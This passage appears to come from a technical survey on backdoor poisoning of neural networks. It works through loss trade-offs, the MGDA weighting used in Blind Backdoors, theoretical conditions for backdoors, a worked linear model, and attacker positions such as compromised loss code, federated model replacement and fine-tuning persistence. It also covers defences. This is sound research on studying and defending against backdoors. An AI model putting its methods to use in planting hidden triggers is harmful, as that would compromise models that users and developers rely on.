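When the terms conflict, no model is best at both, but some models are still plainly worse than others. One model dominates another if it is no worse on either term and better on at least one. Sener and Koltun (2018) use this definition in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, and call a model Pareto-optimal if no other model dominates it. For reviews that contain the name, 40% of them positive, the choice of p gives these losses:

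| Probability of "positive", p | Label given | Clean loss on these reviews | Backdoor loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Negative | 0.696 | 1.204 |
| 0.40 | Negative | 0.673 | 0.916 |
| 0.52 | Positive | 0.702 | 0.654 |
| 0.90 | Positive | 1.424 | 0.105 |

The model with p = 0.40 dominates the one with p = 0.30. Every value from 0.40 upwards is Pareto-optimal, because raising p in that range reduces the backdoor loss but increases the clean loss. The losses change gradually with p, but the label changes only once, at 0.50. An attacker who cared only about labels would stop just above that point, since a higher p adds to the clean loss without changing any label. If the model could separate triggered inputs from ordinary ones, an ideal model would dominate all of these models.

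### A fixed weight or a limit

The simplest way to choose among the compromises is to fix λ in advance. If λ is the number of poisoned reviews for each clean review that contains the name, the best p is (0.4+λ)/(1+λ). This gives a p of 0.90 when λ is 5 and 0.52 when λ is 0.25.

A model that minimises a weighted sum of the clean and backdoor losses, with positive weights, is always Pareto-optimal, because any model that dominated it would have a smaller sum. Sener and Koltun's claim that a weighted sum is valid only when the tasks don't compete is therefore too strong. But the attacker may not know which weight gives an acceptable compromise, and some compromises may not minimise any weighted sum. Suppose three models have clean and backdoor losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). None dominates another, but whatever the weights, at least one of the first two has a weighted average of 0.5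 or less, while the third's is always 0.6. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025) cautions that this limitation doesn't necessarily carry over to networks with far more parameters than they need.

The attacker can instead set a limit on the clean term and minimise the backdoor term within it. If the clean loss on reviews with the name may not exceed 0.80, the best p is about 0.65. A weighted sum with λ ≈ 0.70 has the same solution, but with a limit the attacker chooses how much clean loss to tolerate, and that choice determines the weight. If the limit is on accuracy itself, like the user's threshold in *BadNets*, the attacker still has to train with the loss, then measure clean accuracy on held-out data and adjust.

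### Multi-objective descent

Multi-objective descent recalculates the weights at each training step. Sener and Koltun adapted one such method, the Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA), to deep networks. MGDA weights the clean gradient by α, between 0 and 1, and the backdoor gradient by 1−α, choosing α to make the combined gradient as short as possible. If the combined gradient isn't zero, a small enough step against it lowers both losses.

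Suppose that a model has two parameters, and that the gradient is (1, 0) for the clean term and (0, 2) for the backdoor term. The squared length of the combined gradient is

‖α · (1, 0) + (1−α) · (0, 2)‖² = α² + 4(1−α)²

Its derivative, 2α − 8(1−α), is zero at α = 0.8. The weights are therefore 0.8 on the clean term and 0.2 on the backdoor term, and the combined gradient is (0.8, 0.4). Subtracting s times this gradient from the parameters lowers each term by about 0.8s when s is small. With equal weights the combined gradient would be (0.5, 1), which lowers the clean term by 0.5s and the backdoor term by 2s. For any two different gradients g₁ and g₂, the weight on g₁ is

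α = (g₂ − g₁) · g₂ / ‖g₁ − g₂‖²

with values below 0 replaced by 0 and values above 1 replaced by 1.

MGDA still leaves the attacker a choice of weight through the scale of each loss. If the attacker multiplied the backdoor loss by 2, the gradient of that loss would become (0, 4) and the weight on the clean term would rise to about 0.94. The backdoor loss, in its original units, would then fall only half as fast as the clean loss. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, lists this sensitivity to the scale of the gradients among the method's limitations.

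Now suppose the gradients are (1, 0) and (−2, 0), which point in opposite directions. The squared length is (3α−2)², which is zero at α = 2/3. No small step lowers both terms, so MGDA stops. Minimizing a fixed sum with equal weights would instead lower the backdoor term and raise the clean one. In the review example, the gradients oppose each other at every p between 0.40 and 1. If MGDA started from an honest model with p = 0.40, it would never plant the backdoor.

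A point where MGDA stops is called Pareto-stationary. Every Pareto-optimal model is Pareto-stationary, but Sener and Koltun note that the reverse may not be true. At an exact minimum of the clean term, the clean gradient is zero, so MGDA can put all the weight on that term and stop, even though a flexible network may have other parameters that fit the clean data equally well and also respond to the trigger. In practice, trainers estimate gradients from small batches, and these estimates are rarely exactly zero, so training can continue.

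Gradients can also conflict without being exact opposites. For example, the clean term's gradient might be (1, 0) and the backdoor term's (−1, 1). The cosine of the angle between them is −0.71, where −1 means opposite directions and 1 means the same direction. MGDA gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and a small step against the combined gradient, (0.2, 0.4), lowers both terms. With fixed weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the combined gradient is (0.6, 0.2), and a small step against it lowers the clean term but raises the backdoor term.

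*ATAAT* (2026) reports a conflict of this kind in models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. During ordinary fine-tuning, the cosine between the clean and backdoor gradients is typically well below zero, and the larger clean gradients cancel the backdoor gradients. To avoid this, the paper's method minimises the backdoor loss while keeping the two gradients roughly at right angles. But a negative cosine alone doesn't prove that the two aims are incompatible, since a different weighting of the losses may still improve both.

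Other methods give the clean task priority. *Pmeta-TLA* (2026), an attack on speech classifiers, removes the part of each backdoor gradient that points against the clean gradient. In the example above, (−1, 1) becomes (0, 1), and adding the clean gradient gives (1, 1). A small step then lowers the clean term and leaves the backdoor term almost unchanged. If the gradients were exact opposites, the method would remove the whole backdoor gradient, and the step would follow only the clean gradient.

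### The "Blind Backdoors" experiments

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov brought MGDA to backdoors in 2020, for an attacker who tampers with training code in advance and so can't adjust the weights by trial and error. Their main comparison used a classifier that reads two-digit handwritten numbers. One trigger made it multiply the digits and another made it add them, so an image of 73 should produce 21 or 10. This gave three losses to balance:

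| Training | Accuracy without a trigger | Accuracy on multiplication | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 95.76% | 0.99% | 9.59% |
| Fixed weights of 0.33 on each loss | 94.48% | 94.03% | 93.13% |
| MGDA | 96.04% | 95.47% | 95.17% |

The classifier without the backdoor scores nearly 10% on addition because the two tasks have the same answer when the number in the image, such as 07, equals the sum of its digits.

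MGDA did better than the fixed weights on all three tasks. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov write that it improved main-task accuracy by at least 3%, but the table shows a gain of 1.56 percentage points, and the largest gain, on addition, is only 2.04 points. The backdoored model's lead of 0.28 points over the honest one could easily be chance. The comparison also includes only one fixed setting, so other weights might have matched MGDA, and an attacker free to repeat the training could try several.

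Later work on multi-task learning, though not specifically about backdoors, weakens the case that an attacker needs MGDA to balance clean accuracy against the backdoor. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that simply adding the losses, with standard regularisation and stabilisation, matched or beat more complex optimisers in popular supervised and reinforcement-learning settings. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* also obtained competitive results with fixed weights, although some settings were unstable.

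Most of the other experiments in *Blind Backdoors* showed little trade-off between clean accuracy and the backdoor. An image classifier trained on ImageNet kept its accuracy of 69.1% when the trigger was a small pattern. Accuracy fell to 68.9% with a single-pixel trigger and 68.7% with a physical toy, and all three backdoors worked 99% of the time. A harder backdoor made a face-counting model identify four particular people instead. Its counting accuracy fell from 87.3% to 86.9%, but it identified people correctly only 62% of the time.

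Clean performance can drop more when the hidden task is very different from the clean one. Luzon, Amit and colleagues (*Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks*, 2024) made image classifiers reproduce their training images, piece by piece, in response to coded triggers. Storing 5,000 images reduced classification performance by 9.2% on CIFAR-100 and by 8.77% on VGGFace2, a set of face photographs. This can happen even if the triggers don't resemble ordinary inputs, because both tasks share the network's parameters.

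### When a weight is a poor dial

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, measured a conflict between attack success and trigger size. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, adjusting both the model and the trigger to minimize α times the training loss plus 1−α times the trigger's size. As α increased, the attack succeeded more often but the trigger became larger. Most of the change occurred between α = 0.4 and 0.5, and repeated runs around 0.45 produced triggers of very different sizes.

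The results of this experiment show that small changes in a weight can have large and unpredictable effects. The abrupt change could come from unstable training, or it could mean that most intermediate compromises, like the balanced model with losses of (0.6, 0.6), don't minimise any weighted sum. The results don't show a trade-off between clean accuracy and the backdoor, because the training loss combined clean and poisoned images.

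Liu and colleagues avoid weights by keeping a population of candidate triggers and favouring those that no other candidate dominates. But a trigger too faint to work can still be favoured because no other trigger is fainter. They therefore add a preferred range for each objective, so the attacker still has to decide which compromises are acceptable.

### Triggers too faint to separate

The argument that λ doesn't matter requires triggered and ordinary inputs to differ, but a network may fail to separate inputs that differ only slightly. Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Lies*, tested this with world models, learned simulators that predict the results of actions. A separate controller uses these predictions to decide what to do. The attack alters the world model so that a visual trigger leads the controller to choose the attacker's action. In a task where a simulated arm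 reaches for a target, Riaño and colleagues changed only the trigger. The unmodified model succeeded 81% of the time.

| Trigger | Success on clean inputs | Alignment with the attacker's action (1 = same direction) |
|---|---|---|
| Red patch | 78.0% ± 9.1 | 0.95 |
| Changed body colour | 74.0% ± 3.5 | 0.95 |
| Blue tint over the image | 74.0% ± 8.5 | 0.98 |
| Added noise, up to 32/255 per pixel | 80.7% ± 7.6 | 0.96 |
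| Added noise, up to 8/255 per pixel | 45.0% ± 39.6 | 0.91 |

The faintest trigger still controlled the arm, and the action closely matched the attacker's choice on 95% of triggered steps. The damage appeared on clean inputs. Riaño and colleagues explain that the image encoder could no longer distinguish triggered images from clean ones, so the planted behaviour occurred on both. The average of 45% is a rough figure because the spread is almost as large as the average. The experiment used only two noise levels, so it shows only that the threshold lies somewhere between 8/255 and 32/255 for this model and task.

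The trigger size needed also depends on the clean data. Wang and colleagues show that, for a trigger that shifts every input by the same amount, the outcome depends jointly on the poisoning fraction, the size and direction of the shift, and the distribution of ordinary inputs. A shift of a given size works best in the direction where ordinary inputs become rare most quickly. If ordinary inputs don't vary in some direction, even an arbitrarily small shift in that direction can succeed in theory, because it takes every triggered input outside the range of the clean data. The faint noise in the world-model experiment also changed the pixels, so a sufficiently flexible model could in principle have separated the noisy images from the clean ones, but the trained encoder did not.

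## When one model can meet both aims, with a linear case solved exactly

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, worked out when a family of two-class models contains one that meets both of the attacker's aims perfectly. This depends on the family, the ordinary data and the triggers the attacker can use.

### Spare capacity

Their attacker poisons the training set as in *BadNets*, using inputs from outside the target class and a trigger that doesn't change the true label. The theory assumes that at least one model in the family labels every ordinary input correctly, and that the trainer picks a model that makes the fewest mistakes on the training set. If some model in the family fits all the clean and poisoned examples without a mistake, the attack succeeds, and the model the trainer picks gives the target label to nearly all new triggered inputs from outside the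 target class.

Memorisation capacity measures how much a family of models can learn on top of the ordinary task. Let h be a model that is always right on ordinary inputs. The family can memorise k separate sets of inputs if, for every way of assigning one label to each set, it contains a model that gives those labels and still agrees with h on ordinary inputs with probability 1. The memorisation capacity is the largest k for which such sets exist. It can't exceed the family's VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way.

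Backdoor attacks involve only the sets that a permitted trigger produces from inputs outside the target class. Manoj and Blum prove that a successful attack exists if the family can memorise at least one such set, and that otherwise no attack succeeds by their definition. A capacity of k lets the attacker plant k triggers at once. If the joint loss counted mistakes instead of using cross-entropy, a capacity of at least 1 would mean that some θ brings both terms to zero.

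The MNIST trigger in *BadNets* is a bright mark in a corner that is dark in every ordinary image, and unused pixels like these can provide the spare capacity. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a class by the sign of the total. Suppose that ordinary images score between −3 and 3, and that the trigger raises one corner pixel from 0 to 1. A weight of 6 on that pixel gives every triggered image a score between 3 and 9 and leaves every ordinary score unchanged. More generally, if ordinary inputs occupy only m of the d dimensions that a linear classifier can use, its memorisation capacity is at least d − m.

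The capacity of linear classifiers drops to zero when ordinary inputs fill a convex region without gaps and the boundary has to pass through the origin, because any change to the boundary then mislabels some ordinary inputs. Other families of models can have a positive capacity even when the data fill the whole space. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correct label switches once, and a model's label can switch up to five times. The capacity is at least 2, because the four spare switches form two pairs, and each pair can change the label at a single point, where an ordinary input falls with probability zero.

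The number of poisoned examples that guarantees success grows with the VC dimension divided by the failure rate the attacker will accept. It doesn't depend on the amount of clean data, so φ can shrink towards zero as the clean data grow. But the guarantee is loose. For a linear classifier on 784 pixels and a failure rate of 1%, the formula gives about 78,500 examples times an unspecified constant, while MNIST has only 60,000 training images. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* later showed that a single poisoned example can be enough.

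A capacity of zero rules out only a backdoor with no clean error. An attacker who will accept a few extra mistakes on ordinary inputs may still find a useful compromise.

The trainer's restrictions can also prevent one model from meeting both aims. Suppose that the clean data allow a linear boundary at a distance γ from the nearest example, and that the trigger moves an input by at most γ. A trainer who requires scores of at least 1 on one side and at most −1 on the other can fit the clean data with a weight vector of length 1/γ. To fit a triggered example as well, the trigger must raise its score from −1 or below to at least 1, which requires a weight vector of length at least 2/γ. If the trainer caps the length at 1/γ, no model can fit a sufficiently poisoned training set, and the trainer can treat that failure as a warning.

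### A linear joint loss

Real classes often overlap, so no model labels every input correctly, and trainers usually minimise a smooth loss with a penalty on large parameters. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) studied the joint loss for linear models under these conditions. Their data have two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1, whose inputs follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions of the same shape with means μ and −μ respectively.

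The attacker takes inputs from class −1 until they make up a share φ of the training set, adds s·v to each one and changes its label to +1. Here v is the trigger direction, a vector of length 1, and s is the training trigger strength. The model gives an input x the score θ·x and labels it by the sign. With squared loss, the objective is

J(θ) = (1−φ) · E[ ½(1 − y θ·x)² ] + φ · E[ ½(1 − θ·(x + s v))² ] + (r/2) · ‖θ‖²

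The second average covers only inputs from class −1, and the ridge coefficient r sets the size of the penalty on large parameters. Squared loss is lowest at a score of 1 for class +1 and −1 for class −1, and it penalises a score that overshoots as much as one that falls short by the same amount.

The problem has a short exact solution when the training set is very large compared with the number of features. Let μ have length 1 and be perpendicular to v, let the inputs vary independently with variance 1 in every direction, and set φ = 0.05 and r = 0.25. Let θ_μ and θ_v be the components of θ along μ and v. A component in any other direction would only add noise and increase the penalty, so the best θ has only these two components.

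On ordinary inputs, y times the score averages θ_μ. Triggered inputs have an average score of sθ_v − θ_μ. In both cases the score has variance θ_μ² + θ_v². The average squared loss is half the squared distance between the average score and 1, plus half the variance, which gives

J = 0.475(1 − θ_μ)² + 0.025(1 + θ_μ − sθ_v)² + 0.625(θ_μ² + θ_v²)

At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to θ_μ and θ_v are both zero:

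2.25 θ_μ − 0.05s · θ_v = 0.9

−0.05s · θ_μ + (1.25 + 0.05s²) · θ_v = 0.05s

Solving the two equations gives

θ_v = 0.1575s / (2.8125 + 0.11s²)

θ_μ = (1.125 + 0.0475s²) / (2.8125 + 0.11s²)

These formulas agree with the more general ones that Flynn and colleagues derive. The average input in class −1 has a score of −θ_μ, and a trigger of strength t at test time raises the score to tθ_v − θ_μ. The trigger therefore flips this input's predicted label once t exceeds θ_μ/θ_v.

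| Training strength s | θ_v | θ_μ | Shortfall, 1 + θ_μ − sθ_v | Test strength that flips an average input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.401 | 1.35 | 7.4 |
| 5.06 | 0.142 | 0.416 | 0.70 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 0.067 | 0.430 | 0.08 | 6.4 |

### Why the backdoor peaks

The shortfall is the attacker's target score, 1, minus the average score of triggered training inputs. The second equation is equivalent to 1.25θ_v = 0.05 · s · shortfall. A stronger trigger increases the poisoned examples' effect on θ_v, but it also means a smaller θ_v is enough to fit them. θ_v peaks at s² = 2.8125/0.11, or s ≈ 5.06. Between s = 5.06 and s = 20, the strength roughly quadruples but the shortfall drops to about an eighth of its earlier value, so θ_v falls by about half.

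The clean component keeps rising because the first equation is equivalent to θ_μ = (0.95 − 0.05 · shortfall)/2.2. Apart from the trigger, a poisoned example looks like class −1 but has the label +1, so it pushes θ_μ down until the model fits it. A strong trigger lets the model fit these examples through v with little change to θ_μ. As s grows, θ_μ approaches 0.432. This is still below 0.444, its value if all the data were clean, because the noise in the triggered inputs still adds to the squared loss.

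Training with a stronger trigger can reduce the attack's success here only if the attacker can't also strengthen the trigger at test time. With a test strength of 5, the attack succeeds on 37% of class −1 inputs when the training strength s is 1, on 75% when s is 5.06, and on 41% when s is 20. If the attacker can also use a strength of 20 at test time, the attack on the model trained at s = 20 succeeds on 98%. The result from Flynn and colleagues therefore doesn't contradict the single-example attack on linear models. Flynn and colleagues hold the test trigger fixed because practical limits often apply to it, such as the size of a sticker on a stop sign. The single-example attack can rely on one very large poisoned example because its attacker may also use a very large trigger at test time.

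Adding more poisoned data doesn't necessarily strengthen the backdoor either. At s = 1, raising φ from 0.05 to 0.20 more than triples θ_v, from 0.054 to 0.177. At s = 20, the same change raises θ_v only from 0.067 to 0.068, and raising φ further to 0.40 lowers it to 0.066. The change from 0.05 to 0.20 also lowers θ_μ from 0.430 to 0.388, so the attacker loses clean performance for almost no gain in θ_v.

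### A larger clean component is not always higher accuracy

A linear model's label depends only on the sign of the score, so doubling θ changes no labels. In the worked example, clean accuracy is Φ(θ_μ/√(θ_μ² + θ_v²)), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. This gives 84.1% without a backdoor, 83.9% at s = 1, 82.8% at s = 5.06 and 83.8% at s = 20. Accuracy dips where the backdoor is strongest and then recovers, although θ_μ rises throughout. The model's response to the trigger lowers clean accuracy because ordinary inputs also vary along v, and this variation now adds noise to their scores.

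Flynn and colleagues nevertheless predict that clean accuracy rises with trigger strength. Their main theory covers training sets in which the number of features is comparable to the number of examples. A model trained on such data picks up small random components in many irrelevant directions, and these add a variance ζ to every score, which the paper calls a noise floor. Increasing θ_μ reduces the effect of this noise on accuracy. For example, if ζ = 0.04 and we ignore θ_v, which is zero at both ends of the range, raising θ_μ from 0.400 to 0.432 increases accuracy from 81.4% to 81.8%. With ζ = 0, accuracy would be 84.1% at both values.

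This argument neglects the variance from the trigger component, and whether that is reasonable depends on the data. In the worked example, the trigger component accounts for about 10% of the score's variance at s = 5.06. Using the means and covariance of real photographs, Flynn and colleagues calculate that the trigger terms contribute less than 0.5%, the noise floor 19.7% and the class mean 79.9%. (They give φ as 0.05 in one place and 0.1 in another.) For those photographs, the noise floor contributes far more variance than the trigger, so a steady rise in accuracy is plausible.

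### Which direction suits the backdoor

The worked example gave ordinary inputs the same variance in every direction. If the variance along v alone is smaller, the coefficient 1.25 in the second equation shrinks, and responding to the trigger costs less. The table compares three cases, each at the training strength where θ_v peaks:

| Variance of ordinary inputs along v | Training strength s at the peak | θ_v | Test strength that flips an average input | Clean accuracy |
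|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.06 | 0.142 | 2.9 | 82.8% |
| 0.1 | 2.68 | 0.268 | 1.6 | 83.6% |
| 0 | 2.26 | 0.317 | 1.3 | 84.1% |

When ordinary inputs don't vary along v, clean accuracy is the same as without a backdoor. Here v is the spare dimension that Manoj and Blum describe, although the classes overlap and the loss is different. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* proves a stronger version for a linear model with a single poisoned example. If ordinary inputs have no component along that example, the poisoned model gives them the same outputs as the clean model would.

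For squared loss, Flynn and colleagues prove that among all triggers of the same strength, the one along the direction of least variance produces the largest θ_v. The earlier theory of Wang and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion.

### What is proved, and for which models

Flynn and colleagues report three results: the clean component rises with training strength, the trigger component peaks at a finite strength, and the direction of least variance is the most damaging. The support for each one depends on the model:

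| Result | Squared loss | Other convex losses, such as logistic loss | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean component rises | Proved | Proved in part, for very large samples | Clean accuracy rose in tests |
| Trigger component peaks | Proved, with exactly one peak | Proved, but there may be several peaks | Attack success peaked in tests |
| Direction of least variance is best | Proved | Supported by tests with logistic loss | Supported by tests |

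The proofs for squared loss leave errors that vanish as the numbers of features and examples grow together. Logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, behaves a little differently because it never penalises a score for being too high. Once a strong trigger has moved the poisoned examples far onto the attacker's side of the decision boundary, they contribute almost no gradient. The trigger component then shrinks at least as fast as (ln s)/s, up to a constant factor.

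With very large samples, the whole logistic model also converges to the one that training would produce without the backdoor term. Under squared loss, the clean component stops slightly short, at 0.432 instead of 0.442 in the worked example. For intermediate strengths, Flynn and colleagues prove that one gradient step on the joint loss, starting from the backdoor-free model, always reduces the clean component. This supports the claim that poisoning holds the component down but doesn't prove that the component rises with every increase in s.

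All three results assume that the classes share one covariance, that φ is below one half, and that the trigger is a fixed vector added to each input. The trigger must also be almost perpendicular to the class mean, and remain so when the covariance acts on it. Flynn and colleagues argue that this is typical, because unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and small patches aren't designed to resemble a class. Using a tennis ball as the trigger for the class "tennis ball" would break the perpendicularity assumption.

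### Tests on photographs

Flynn and colleagues tested the theory on the aeroplanes and cars in CIFAR-10. They pooled the 12,000 images and used about 9,600 for training. Each image had 3,072 features, so the numbers of features and training examples were comparable. They poisoned 5% of the training set by adding a small corner patch to aeroplanes and labelling them as cars. The training strength ranged from 0 to 1.5, while the test strength stayed at 0.5. They repeated each experiment 25 times.

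In logistic regression, which is a linear model, clean accuracy rose steadily with training strength, while attack success rose and then fell. Training the same model on artificial Gaussian data with the photographs' means and covariance gave closely matching curves, and the theory's predictions also matched closely. So treating the photographs as Gaussian made little difference for a linear model on these two classes.

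ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers, showed the same pattern. To test the effect of the trigger's direction, Flynn and colleagues kept its strength at 0.5 in both training and testing and pointed it along 20 directions, from those in which the images vary least to those in which they vary most. The attack worked best along directions of low variance.

None of the proofs covers deep networks, which can learn features instead of weighing fixed pixels. The mechanism could still apply to deep networks, since examples that a network already fits confidently have little effect on its parameters. It would also fit the world-model experiment, in which the faintest noise trigger damaged clean performance the most. But the deep-network evidence comes from one architecture and one pair of classes, and the tests of strength used a single patch. Flynn and colleagues leave to future work both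 problems with more than two classes and a proof for networks that learn their own features.

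## Attackers who control the training run or the weights

The linear example shows which parameters minimise the joint loss J, but an attacker needs enough control over the training to reach them. How close they can get depends on whether their data resemble the victim's, whether they choose the loss and the weight λ, and whether they decide when training stops. A low J is useful to the attacker only if the victim uses the parameters unchanged. The victim must also test the model only on clean data, because J includes no penalty for being caught.

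Few attackers meet all five conditions. The table shows who makes each choice in the main cases:

| Attacker's position | Training data | Loss | Optimiser and stopping point | Final weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm hired to train the model | Attacker, starting from the user's data | Attacker | Attacker | Attacker |
| Author of compromised loss code | Victim | Attacker | Victim | Victim's training run |
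| One participant in federated learning | Attacker on their own device, others on theirs | Attacker on their own device, others on theirs | Attacker on their own device, server overall | Server, by averaging |
| Supplier of a model that the victim fine-tunes | Attacker, then victim | Attacker, then victim | Attacker, then victim | Victim |
| Supplier of a model that the victim leaves frozen | Attacker | Attacker | Attacker | Attacker |
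| Editor of a finished model | Original developer | Original developer | Original developer | Attacker |
| Data-only attacker | Victim, except for the poisoned share | Victim | Victim | Victim |

### Outsourced training

Guo and colleagues use the term "full control" for an attacker who runs the training, such as a firm that trains a model for a user who lacks the computers to do it. This attacker knows every detail of the process and can change the data, labels, loss and settings such as the learning rate. The user can only test the finished model and watch its inputs and outputs, and may not be able to look inside it.

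*BadNets* suggests that the user's accuracy threshold could come from experience, a simpler model trained in-house or a contract. The attacker never sees the user's validation set, so the clean term only estimates what the user will measure. Suppose the threshold is 89% and the user tests 1,000 signs. If the accuracies in *BadNets* are taken as exact, the clean traffic-sign network (90.0%) would pass about 87% of the time and the network with the yellow-square backdoor (89.3%) about 64%. A network would need a true accuracy of about 91% to pass 99% of the time. An attacker who wants to be sure of acceptance therefore needs a margin above the threshold, which minimising J doesn't guarantee.

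Gu and colleagues allow the attacker to change the training procedure in any way, or even to set the parameters by hand. But they planted their backdoors by ordinary training on poisoned data, so λ was still φ/(1−φ). Guo and colleagues write their sum of clean and poisoned losses specifically for an attacker who does not control the training. The joint loss therefore describes an honest trainer with poisoned data at least as well as it describes an attacker with full control, who could minimise something else, such as the backdoor term subject to a limit on the clean term.

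An attacker with full control can also repeat the training and deliver only the best result. In the world-model experiment, clean performance with the faintest trigger varied widely, so an attacker with a single attempt might get a poor model, but one who could train and test ten could choose a better one than average. Published averages can therefore understate what an attacker who can repeat the training can achieve.

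### Compromised loss code

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov studied an attacker who controls only the loss. This attacker slips altered code into software that other people use for training. The attacker knows the task, the likely architectures and general kind of data, but never sees the training data, the settings or the finished model.

The altered code makes triggered copies of the victim's examples and returns the joint loss instead of the ordinary one. The victim's optimiser then minimises the loss the attacker wrote. Because the code makes the triggered copies during training, searching the stored training data for poisoned examples would find nothing.

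The attacker can't adjust the loss weights by trial and error, so the code sets them during training, using MGDA. The attacker also can't choose when training stops or discard a failed run, and may not learn whether the attack worked until they can try the deployed model.

The matching safeguard is code review. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the tests in three popular code libraries checked the shape of the loss but not its value. In the earlier road-sign example, the honest loss on a photograph was 0.105 and the joint loss was 0.233 before the model learned the backdoor. Both are single numbers, so a test of shape would accept either. A test that independently recalculated the loss on a fixed model and a fixed set of examples would expose the difference. Even after the model had learned the backdoor, the joint loss would be 0.111, about 6% too high. The test should include a well-trained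 model, because the altered code can stay inactive until training has nearly converged. The extra calculations also slow training, which might alert a careful user.

### One participant among many

In federated learning, many devices train one shared model without pooling their data. A server sends the current model to a random selection of participants, each participant trains it on private data, and the server combines the changes. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, give the rule as

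θ_new = θ_old + (η/n) · Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ_old)

where n is the total number of participants, θᵢ is the model that participant i sends back, and the sum runs over the m participants in that round. The server's learning rate η controls how far the shared model moves. If η = n/m, the new model is simply the average of the submitted ones.

An attacker who has taken over one phone can choose the data, loss and settings for training on that phone, and can alter the resulting weights before sending them to the server. But if the server averages 100 models, the attacker's model contributes only a hundredth of the average. The average may therefore have no backdoor, even if the attacker's own model has a very low joint loss. The attacker needs a low joint loss J at the averaged weights θ_new, which also depend on 99 models that other people trained.

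Bagdasaryan and colleagues countered this dilution with a method they call model replacement, in which the attacker scales up the change it sends so that roughly the intended change remains after averaging. A single participant in a single round could bring the shared model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, an attacker who controlled training on 8 participants' devices could reach 50% backdoor accuracy, whereas an attacker who only poisoned data needed 400 participants.

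When *Curse or Redemption?* (2021) scaled up malicious models by factors of 5 and 10, attack success rose only slightly and the shared model's accuracy fell. The paper adds that the server can detect such models as outliers and that privacy protections make the scaling difficult in practice, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that privacy protection helps the attacker. The two papers partly discuss different protections. Secure aggregation hides individual contributions from the server, so the server can't look for outliers. Differential privacy for participants limits each one's influence on the model, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that it weakened their attack, although it also reduced accuracy on the main task.

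*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) considers a simpler defence, in which the server shrinks any change longer than a limit M. With 100 participants in each round, one attacker can then move the shared model by at most M/100. If the nearest backdoored model were at a distance of 5M, an attacker with one device in every round would need at least 500 rounds, even if nobody else's training pulled the model back. The attacker now has to minimise the joint loss subject to a limit on distance:

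minimise J(θ) subject to ‖θ − θ_old‖ ≤ limit

If the victim tests for backdoors as well as accuracy, an attacker who controls the loss can add a term that penalises detection. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report getting past existing defences this way, as do Bagdasaryan and colleagues. Passing a backdoor test therefore doesn't replace knowing who wrote the code and who trained the model.

Participants keep updating a federated model after the attacker's round ends, even while people are using it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore want the backdoor to last for several rounds, a goal that J doesn't include. They report that an attacker controlling fewer than 1% of the participants could keep the shared model from unlearning the backdoor.

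### When the victim keeps training

The same problem arises when someone downloads a trained model and fine-tunes it, meaning that they continue the training on data of their own. Let A(θ) stand for the parameters that the victim ends up with after starting from θ. The attacker's objective is now

minimise over θ: J( A(θ) )

with both terms of J measured on the victim's task. This is a bilevel problem, because the attacker's choice of θ counts only after the victim has solved an optimisation of their own. Gu and colleagues had already stated the attacker's two goals for an adapted model in 2017, in terms of labels. An early attack on language models designed around the problem came from Kurita and colleagues, in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020).

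If fine-tuning led to the same parameters A(θ) from every starting point θ, the attacker would have no influence. The attack therefore requires A(θ) to depend on θ, either because the victim stops early or because many different parameters fit the victim's data equally well.

The linear model from the previous section shows how this can happen. Suppose the victim fine-tunes it on clean data with squared loss and no penalty on large parameters. The trigger component θ_v affects the clean loss only through the term ½σ²θ_v², where σ² is the variance of ordinary inputs along the trigger direction. The gradient is σ²θ_v, so each step of size 0.01 multiplies θ_v by 1 − 0.01σ²:

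| Variance along the trigger direction, σ² | θ_v remaining after 100 steps | θ_v remaining after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 61% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

When ordinary inputs don't vary along the trigger direction (σ² = 0), fine-tuning on clean data alone will not change θ_v. Adding a penalty on large parameters does shrink it. With the ridge coefficient of 0.25 used earlier, 78% of θ_v would remain after 100 steps and 29% after 500. In a deep network, fine-tuning can also change the features on which the trigger depends, so this example explains why a backdoor may survive, but we can't use it to predict how much of the backdoor will remain.

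### Experiments on persistence

Gu and colleagues tested whether their backdoor would persist when a user adapted the backdoored network from American to Swedish traffic signs. The user retrained the last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish images and left the earlier, convolutional layers unchanged. The attacker wanted only to cause mistakes, so lower accuracy on triggered signs means a more successful attack.

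| Swedish network built from | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on triggered signs |
|---|---|---|
| Honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored American network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored network, trigger response strengthened | 68.3% | 45.1% |

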